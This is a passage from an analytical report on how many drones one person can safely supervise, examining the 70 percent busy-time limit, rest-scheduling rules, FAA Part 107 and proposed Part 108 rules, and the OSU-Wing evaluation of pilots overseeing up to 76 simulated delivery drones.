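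Adding wait times made the predictions fairly consistent across team sizes, but the predictions were lower than the best team size that Crandall and Cummings observed. In a small team, robots wait less but operators also leave them alone for less time, and the two changes roughly cancel out. None of the methods reliably predicted the right number. A planner can use the conversion for a first estimate, but then has to measure waits and mistakes, as well as busy time again, with about that many drones.

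### Adjusting the work instead of the fleet

Some designs adjust the crew, the automation or the flow of tasks when busy time gets too high.

Crew size is the simplest variable to adjust. A planner can simulate a mission with different numbers of operators and reject any crew whose members are busy more than 70 percent of the time. Suppose 24 drones each take 10 percent of an operator's time, and every operator also spends 20 percent on messages. The planner would reject a crew of four, who would each be busy 80 percent of the time, but accept a crew of five, who would each be busy 68 percent of the time.

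But the number of operators needed depends on the period over which busy time is averaged. If each drone takes 15 percent of an operator's time during a ten-minute rush, five operators are busy for 92 percent of it. A planner who applies the limit to every ten-minute period needs eight operators, while one who applies it to the whole shift needs five.

Automation can also take over some tasks when the operator's load passes a set level, but it needs a second, lower level for returning them. Suppose an operator is busy 75 percent of the time, including 20 percent on messages, and the software takes over the messages when busy time passes 70 percent. Busy time drops to 55 percent. If the software returned the messages as soon as busy time was below 70 percent, busy time would go back to 75 and the software would have to take them again. It should wait until busy time without messages falls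 below 50 percent, so that the total stays below 70 when the messages are returned. 70 percent may also be the wrong level for taking over tasks, since the best switching points in Rusnock's simulations varied with the task and the designer's goal.

Under task-release rules, software holds new tasks in a queue until the operator has had enough rest. It never discards a task, but some start later.

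### Why rest could increase output

A task-release rule needs a measure of how busy the operator has been lately. Savla and Frazzoli (2009), in *Maximally Stabilizing Task Release Control Policy for a Dynamical Queue*, use a running figure, $x$, that follows

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \frac{b - x}{\tau}$$

Here $b$ is 1 while the operator is working and 0 otherwise. The figure rises towards 100 percent during work and falls towards zero during rest. The constant $\tau$ sets how quickly the effect of past work fades. If $\tau$ is 100 seconds, it halves about every 69 seconds.

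Savla and Frazzoli assume that the time a task takes depends on the value of $x$ when the task begins. For identical tasks that arrive at regular intervals, they proved that the operator can keep up with the fastest possible flow of tasks under a simple rule, which releases a task only when $x$ is below a fixed level.

Holding work back can raise output because busy operators are slow in this model. Savla and Frazzoli, in *Dynamical Queue-based Task Management Policies for Human Operators*, use a curve from an experiment they had published with colleagues in 2008, in which a task takes $229x^2 - 267x + 99$ seconds. From the curve, one can work out how many tasks an operator would finish per hour at different levels of busy time:

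| Busy time, held steady | Seconds of work per task | Tasks finished per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23 | 79 |
| 60% | 21 | 102 |
| 66% | 23 | 105 |
| 70% | 24 | 104 |
| 80% | 32 | 90 |
| 90% | 44 | 73 |
| 100% | 61 | 59 |

An operator who rests for a third of the time finishes 105 tasks an hour, and one who never rests finishes 59. If each drone needs help 12 times an hour, the first operator can keep up with eight drones and the second with four.

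This is about as close as anyone has come to deriving a limit near 70 percent from data on people. Performance changes smoothly with busy time, without a sudden drop. People work fastest at 58 percent busy time, and output is nearly the same anywhere from 60 to 70 percent. The threshold comes from the release rule, which would require one even if the operator slowed down gradually.

The data behind the curve are also limited. Savla and Frazzoli call the experiment a "loose experimental justification" of their model. The curve covers speed but not accuracy, which they planned to add later. Slow work also raises busy time, so high busy time may be partly a result of the operator's slowness rather than its cause.

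Another of their results shows how much the model can differ from real people. They proved that an operator can keep up with more tasks when task lengths vary than when they are all equal, given the same average amount of work. Their extreme example mixes many tiny tasks with a few enormous ones, each of which takes about 70 minutes at the operator's best speed. In the model, an operator who starts such a task well rested works at full speed to the end, because speed depends only on the operator's busy time when the task starts. A real operator would presumably slow down at some point in those 70 minutes.

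### A rule with a target of 70 percent

Vaibhav Srivastava and three co-authors worked out a complete rule of this kind in *Mixed Human-Robot Team Surveillance*. In their simulated mission, a drone flies between four regions and collects evidence, and an operator decides whether anything unusual is going on in each region. The software suggests how long to spend on each decision and when to rest. The rule for resting has four steps:

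1. While the operator works, the software updates the running figure for busy time, with $\tau$ set to 100.
2. When the operator finishes a task, the software compares the figure with 85 percent. If it is lower, the next task can start at once.
3. If the figure is higher, the software suggests a rest of $\tau \ln(x/0.7)$.
4. During the rest, the figure sinks to exactly 70 percent, and the operator goes back to work.

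Suppose time is measured in seconds, and an operator whose busy-time figure is 80 percent spends 40 seconds on a task. The figure rises to $1 - 0.2\,e^{-0.4}$, or 86.6 percent. This is above the 70 percent limit, so the software suggests a rest of $100 \ln(0.866/0.7)$, or 21 seconds.

If there is always another task waiting, the rule keeps the operator busy at least 78 percent of the time, not 70. Busy time takes 69 seconds of steady work to rise from 70 to 85 percent, then 19 seconds of rest to fall back to 70. A manager who assigned drones based on the software's "target 70 percent" setting would therefore give the operator more work than intended.

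The 70 percent target has little support. Srivastava and his co-authors define the target as the level of busy time at which operators lose the least time before engaging with a task, but they set it to 70 percent in their example without deriving the number. Their formula for the lost time, $45 - 155x + 132x^2$, is lowest at 59 percent. Using that target would lengthen the 21-second rest to 39 seconds. They may have picked 70 percent because it was the customary figure.

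They say the upper line should be low enough that the lost time varies little between the target and the line. But by their formula, the lost time rises from 1.2 seconds at 70 percent to 8.6 seconds at 85 percent.

*Adaptive Attention Allocation in Human-Robot Systems*, by Srivastava, Surana and Bullo, describes a slightly earlier version of the system, in which the software chooses the length of each rest and must keep busy time between 50 and 90 percent, with no target of 70. In its model, tasks take the least time when the operator is busy exactly 50 percent of the time. The target evidently depends as much on the modeller as on the operator.

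Neither surveillance system had been tested with people when its designers described it. *A Dynamical Queue Approach to Intelligent Task Management for Human Operators* (Frazzoli and Savla, 2012) reports preliminary evidence that the simpler release rule suits human operators.

A rest rule also needs an exception for emergencies. Suppose all seven drones in the earlier example lose their link while the operator's running busy-time figure is at 70 percent. Under Srivastava's rule, the software would suggest a 23-second rest after the third drone and another after the sixth. If the operator took both rests and worked at a steady pace, the last drone would wait 225 seconds instead of 180.

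In a second experiment, Crandall and colleagues tested software that used a model to work out which robot needed attention next. They concluded that such software should guide operators rather than dictate to them, because small changes in the situation can make the model wrong. It seems sensible to treat rests the same way, with the software suggesting a rest and the operator free to refuse it when a drone is in trouble.

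## Do current drone rules and programmes use the limit?

The FAA's summary of its planned rule for long-distance drone flights doesn't include the 70 percent limit or any other measure of busy time. The FAA intends to judge case by case whether a company may fly several drones at once. Researchers who evaluated pilots at the delivery company Wing used body sensors, the pilots' own ratings and questions about the situation, and didn't measure busy time.

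### One drone at a time

The US rules for small drones, known as Part 107, took effect in August 2016. Without a waiver, a person may fly only one drone at a time, so nobody has to calculate the pilot's workload. According to the FAA's *Drone Integration BVLOS Concept of Operations* (2025), Part 107 kept the old aviation principle that every pilot must see and avoid other aircraft. Pilots must therefore keep their drone in sight. The one-drone limit fits this principle, but it can't be used to work out how many self-flying drones a person can supervise.

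Companies that want to do more need individual approval. FAA experts have assessed complex operations one at a time, and the agency has issued thousands of waivers of various kinds. Companies can also get a certificate under Part 135, the rules for charter airlines and similar carriers. According to the FAA's *Drone Normalization Strategy Report Update 2026* (2026), seven drone operators now have one. The conditions in individual approvals have grown more alike over time, and the FAA sees this as a reason to write a general rule. A common limit on busy time could in principle develop the same way.

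### As many as a person can safely manage

The general rule will be Part 108, which covers routine flights beyond the pilot's line of sight. The FAA published a proposal in August 2025 and sent the final version for government review on 10 July 2026. The contents of that version were not yet public when Harrison (2026) reported on the review in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*. The review was still going on four days before the FAA's legal deadline of 7 December 2026, according to Ryan (2026) in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. The known staffing requirements therefore come from the proposal, and the final rule may differ.

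The proposal replaces the pilot with a "flight coordinator", who oversees the drones and intervenes if something becomes unsafe. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), coordinators would give high-level commands through automated systems instead of controlling drones directly. Industry groups objected that this rules out traditional piloting. Using only high-level commands should make large fleets easier to supervise, since steering a drone takes up all of a person's time, while sending it home may take a few seconds. But a coordinator who can't steer has fewer options when the automation fails.

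The closest thing to a limit per person is a general safety requirement. According to *The BVLOS Rulemaking* (Nilsson, 2025), the proposal would bar a company from assigning a coordinator more drones than the coordinator can safely manage in both normal and emergency conditions, as assessed by FAA-approved standards. The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* adds that the agency would evaluate proposals to fly multiple drones case by case, but it gives no number of drones per person.

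A company could still use busy time as part of its argument, and the FAA-approved standards could include a busy-time limit. But average busy time over a shift would not be enough, because the requirement also covers emergencies, when many drones may need help at once.

Permits under the proposal would also limit the size of a company's fleet. This is easy to confuse with a limit on how many drones one person can supervise, but a company with 100 drones could employ one coordinator or ten.

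Under the proposal, coordinators would not need a pilot's certificate. DroneXL (2025) quotes the FAA's reasoning that certification does not suit the highly automated flights the agency has in mind. Pilot Institute, a training company, disagreed in comments reported by DroneXL (2025). It pointed out that dispatchers for crewed aircraft need a certificate and 200 hours of approved training, while the proposal has no comparable standard test for coordinators. This matters for any limit based on measured task times, because new coordinators may be slower than the people who were timed.

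The FAA also hasn't settled how much coordinators will have to watch for other aircraft. Under the proposal, drones would automatically avoid aircraft that broadcast their position, and in some places aircraft that don't broadcast would have to give way to drones. In January 2026, the FAA reopened discussion of its *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* and asked for more comments on broadcasting equipment and right of way. Ryan writes that government auditors later found gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance. Until the FAA settles these points, a company can't estimate with much confidence how long a coordinator's tasks will take, because looking out for crewed aircraft may be the largest of them, as it was for Wing's pilots.

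### Seventy-six drones and one pilot

Wing's system assigns orders, and the drones fly the deliveries without pilots steering them. A pilot can pause the system, so that no more drones leave, or order drones to land immediately, which happens very rarely. Most of the job is watching a map of crewed aircraft, checking the weather and deciding whether to pause.

Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024), in *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, tested whether this job gets harder with more drones. (PIC stands for pilot in command.) The researchers, from Oregon State University, used Wing's simulator, pilots and training facility. Seven pilots took part, but the results exclude one because the simulator had the wrong settings for that pilot. The other six were men aged 28 to 45.

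Each pilot supervised simulated deliveries around Dallas and Fort Worth in two one-hour sessions on the same day. In the first session, about 30 drones were in the air, launched from 10 sites for half the pilots and from 24 sites for the other half. In the second session, all the pilots had 24 sites, with an average of 76 drones in the air and a maximum of 96. The researchers had set the simulator to allow up to 200 drones per pilot, but the FAA has not approved that number.

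Every session had the same six parts of ten minutes each:

1. Normal deliveries
2. A crewed aircraft that comes close enough to need watching
3. Normal deliveries
4. Two such aircraft
5. Normal deliveries
6. Bad weather, in which the pilot should pause the system

The researchers used body sensors to estimate workload on the same scale as in the trial with 100 robots, which Adams also studied. A score of 60 or more out of 100 counted as overload. This time they could also use an eye tracker and armbands that recorded muscle activity. The pilots rated their own workload twice in every part and answered three questions about what was happening or about to happen.

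| | 10 sites, fewer drones | 24 sites, fewer drones | 24 sites, more drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Average number of drones in the air | 27 | 31 | 76 |
| Workload estimated from sensors | 28.5 | 29.4 | 29.2 |
| Workload rated by pilots | 24.0 | 20.8 | 18.4 |
| Questions answered correctly | 92.6% | 92.6% | 96.3% |

Workload was almost the same with 76 drones as with 30, and average estimates stayed well below the overload threshold. Adams and colleagues conclude that the results "debunk" the theory that pilots do worse with more drones.

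That claim is too strong. Every pilot supervised the larger fleet second, after an hour of practice, and several said they hadn't known what to expect in the first session. Practice could have hidden an increase in workload, and adding more pilots would not fix this unless some of them started with the larger fleet. The researchers had also predicted that they would find no difference, and a study of six people can easily miss a real one.

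The result is still believable for this job. One pause command covers the whole fleet, so a pilot with 76 drones does not have to give it more often than a pilot with 30. The number of drones would probably matter more if each drone regularly needed its own decision. The evaluation left out the command to land and, unlike in real operations, pilots did not have to talk to staff at the launch sites.

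The workload measures are also less precise than they look. Pilots rated seven kinds of workload from 1 to 7, and the researchers converted the total to a percentage of the maximum, 49. A pilot who chose the lowest rating every time would score about 14 out of 100, so an average of 18.4 is close to the bottom of the scale. The researchers were surprised that the sensors gave some of their lowest workload estimates while two crewed aircraft were nearby. Either the pilots found that part easy, or the sensors failed to detect some of their effort.

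### A prediction of overload

Before an approval, a company may have nothing but a calculation to show how busy its pilots will be. The Wing evaluation shows how wrong a calculation of workload can be. Adams and colleagues modelled the job in IMPRINT Pro, a program that predicts workload from a list of tasks. The program normally adds the same amount of workload for each extra drone. They thought this unrealistic for drones that need only watching, and used a curve that flattens out:

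$$w = a\,(1 + 0.5 \ln n)$$

Here $a$ is the workload of watching one drone and $n$ is the number of drones. Going from 30 drones to 76 raises the result by 17 percent, compared with 153 percent under the program's usual method. The researchers chose the factor of 0.5 from earlier projects.

Even with the gentler curve, the model predicted an average workload of 78 with the smaller fleets and 92 with the larger one. Both figures are far above the overload line and about three times the workload the sensors measured. The researchers blame the limits of the program and the lack of good models for this kind of work for the gap. A regulator who relied on the prediction would have refused to let one pilot supervise even 27 drones.

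A busy-time calculation could go wrong in the same way, since it also depends on a list of tasks and on assumptions about how those tasks increase with fleet size. But it would be easier to check, because seconds of work are easier to observe than units of workload.

### How busy were Wing's pilots?

Adams and colleagues did not calculate busy time, but they recorded where the pilots looked and how often they used the displays or consulted other materials. One can make two very different estimates from these records:

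| | First session, fewer drones | Second session, more drones |
|---|---|---|
| Share of recorded looking time spent on the displays | 78% | 82% |
| Average number of interactions in the hour | 263 | 206 |
| Busy time if each interaction takes 3 seconds | 22% | 17% |

If watching counts as work, the pilots were busy more than 70 percent of the time in both sessions, and slightly busier with the larger fleet. If only interactions count, they were far below 70 percent, and less busy with the larger fleet. The second result assumes that each interaction takes 3 seconds. At 10 seconds, busy time would be 73 percent with the smaller fleet and 57 percent with the larger one. A rule that capped busy time at 70 percent without defining busy time could therefore forbid this job or easily allow it.

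The differences between pilots were also much larger than the difference between the two sessions. The least active pilot had 83 interactions in an hour and the most active had 548. At 3 seconds each, those interactions would take up 7 percent and 46 percent of the hour. A company that tested only one or two pilots could get a result almost anywhere in that range.

The number of launch sites may matter more than the number of drones. In the first session, pilots with 24 sites had nearly twice as many interactions as pilots with 10 sites, although the fleets were about the same size. But each group had only three pilots, so one very active person could account for much of the difference.

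### The change in the weather

The pilots' main lapse in the evaluation had little to do with how busy they were. Near the end of each session, the weather report changed to conditions in which the pilot should have paused deliveries. The researchers had told most of the pilots roughly when to expect an update. In the first session, four of the six pilots had neither noticed nor reacted to the change after more than two minutes, and three still hadn't after more than five. In the second session, with more than twice as many drones, only one pilot failed the later check. The researchers attributed the improvement to learning.

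The pilots' high scores on the questions, 93 to 96 percent, hide this problem. Twelve of the 18 questions in each session asked whether the pilot expected to change the system's status or operation soon, and the right answer was nearly always no. The other six asked which aircraft was behaving most erratically. When no aircraft was coming close, the researchers accepted any aircraft on the screen as the answer. A pilot who said "no" every time, named any aircraft on the screen and never paused the system would have got at least 14 of the 18 right, or 78 percent, which makes the actual scores less impressive.

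A limit on busy time would not have caught these lapses, because overlooking the weather report lowers busy time, just as overlooking drones did in Cummings and Mitchell's simulation. An alarm for bad weather would probably help more than a smaller fleet. The real system may already make bad weather easier to notice than the evaluation did, which showed it as a line of coded text on a slide.

### Two hundred simulated aircraft

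Military and other high-stakes programmes also quote large numbers of aircraft, but these mean little without a description of what the person does. The software in *GURU* coordinates simulated teams of 200 aircraft. The person sets goals and limits, approves important actions and can override the system, while software checks every important action against fixed rules before it happens. The figure of 200 is the size of the simulated team, not a measurement of how many aircraft a person can supervise.

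The person's busy time would depend mostly on the approvals. If each of the 200 aircraft needed one 15-second approval an hour, the person would spend 50 minutes of every hour on approvals and be busy 83 percent of the time. If the person instead approved one plan an hour for each group of ten aircraft, at one minute per plan, the approvals would take 20 minutes, or 33 percent of the time. The commanders in the 100-robot trial worked in a way closer to this group approval.

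The grouped approvals would satisfy the 70 percent limit, but each one would cover ten aircraft, so a careless approval could do more damage. Someone deciding whether to allow such a system would also want to know how often people approve a bad plan.

*GURU* also describes US guidance from June 2026 on AI for national security, which requires AI systems in use to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and to pass rigorous testing. These requirements apply to the machine and do not limit how many aircraft one person may supervise, so a system could meet all of them while its operator had too many approvals to read.

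### What a busy-time test would need

A company that wanted to use busy time in an application to the FAA would first have to list the operator's tasks. For a job like Wing's, the company would have to state whether watching the map of crewed aircraft counts, since that alone can change the measured busy time from about 20 percent to about 80. The list should also include work outside the main display, such as reading the weather and talking to launch-site staff.

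The company would then need to log the time spent on each task, including time spent thinking. The log should also record when each problem began, so that the FAA can see how long it went unnoticed. For the weather change, the useful figure is the time from the start of the change until the pilot paused the system.

Busy time should be measured over short periods as well as the whole shift. When one crewed aircraft came close, Wing's pilots averaged 53 interactions in ten minutes, compared with 37 in normal periods. At 3 seconds per interaction, busy time rises only from 19 to 27 percent. But if all the extra interactions fell within two minutes, the pilot would be busy for 59 percent of that time.

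Failures need their own tests. The unexpected events in the Wing evaluation were crewed aircraft and bad weather, and pilots could handle either with at most one command. A fuller test would include drones that lose their link, a launch site that suddenly closes, and several drones that need separate instructions at once. For each, the company would need to set a safe response time in advance and show that its coordinators meet it. This would address the proposal's requirement about emergencies more directly than any average.

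The test should also cover several fleet sizes, with different coordinators starting at different sizes so that practice does not favour the largest fleet. Otherwise, the company could not show that its coordinators do well below its chosen limit and worse above it. If they do equally well when they are busy 60, 70 and 80 percent of the time, the company has evidence for its fleet size but not for a 70 percent limit.

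The FAA could also judge companies by their results. The proposal would require companies to record the time and length of every flight and who was assigned to it, which is enough to work out how many drones each person had in the air at any moment. Companies would also have to report unplanned landings and losses of control or communication, so the FAA could check whether these incidents become more common as the number of drones per person rises.

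Serious incidents are so rare that incident records are slow to show whether each person is supervising too many drones. Suppose one flight in 10,000 ends in an unplanned landing when each person supervises 20 drones, and two in 10,000 do when each supervises 40. A company would need about 235,000 flights with each arrangement to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. A simulator test of busy time and response times takes days. Companies will therefore probably need a test like this before they start flying, and can use incident records afterwards to check whether the number of drones they chose was safe.
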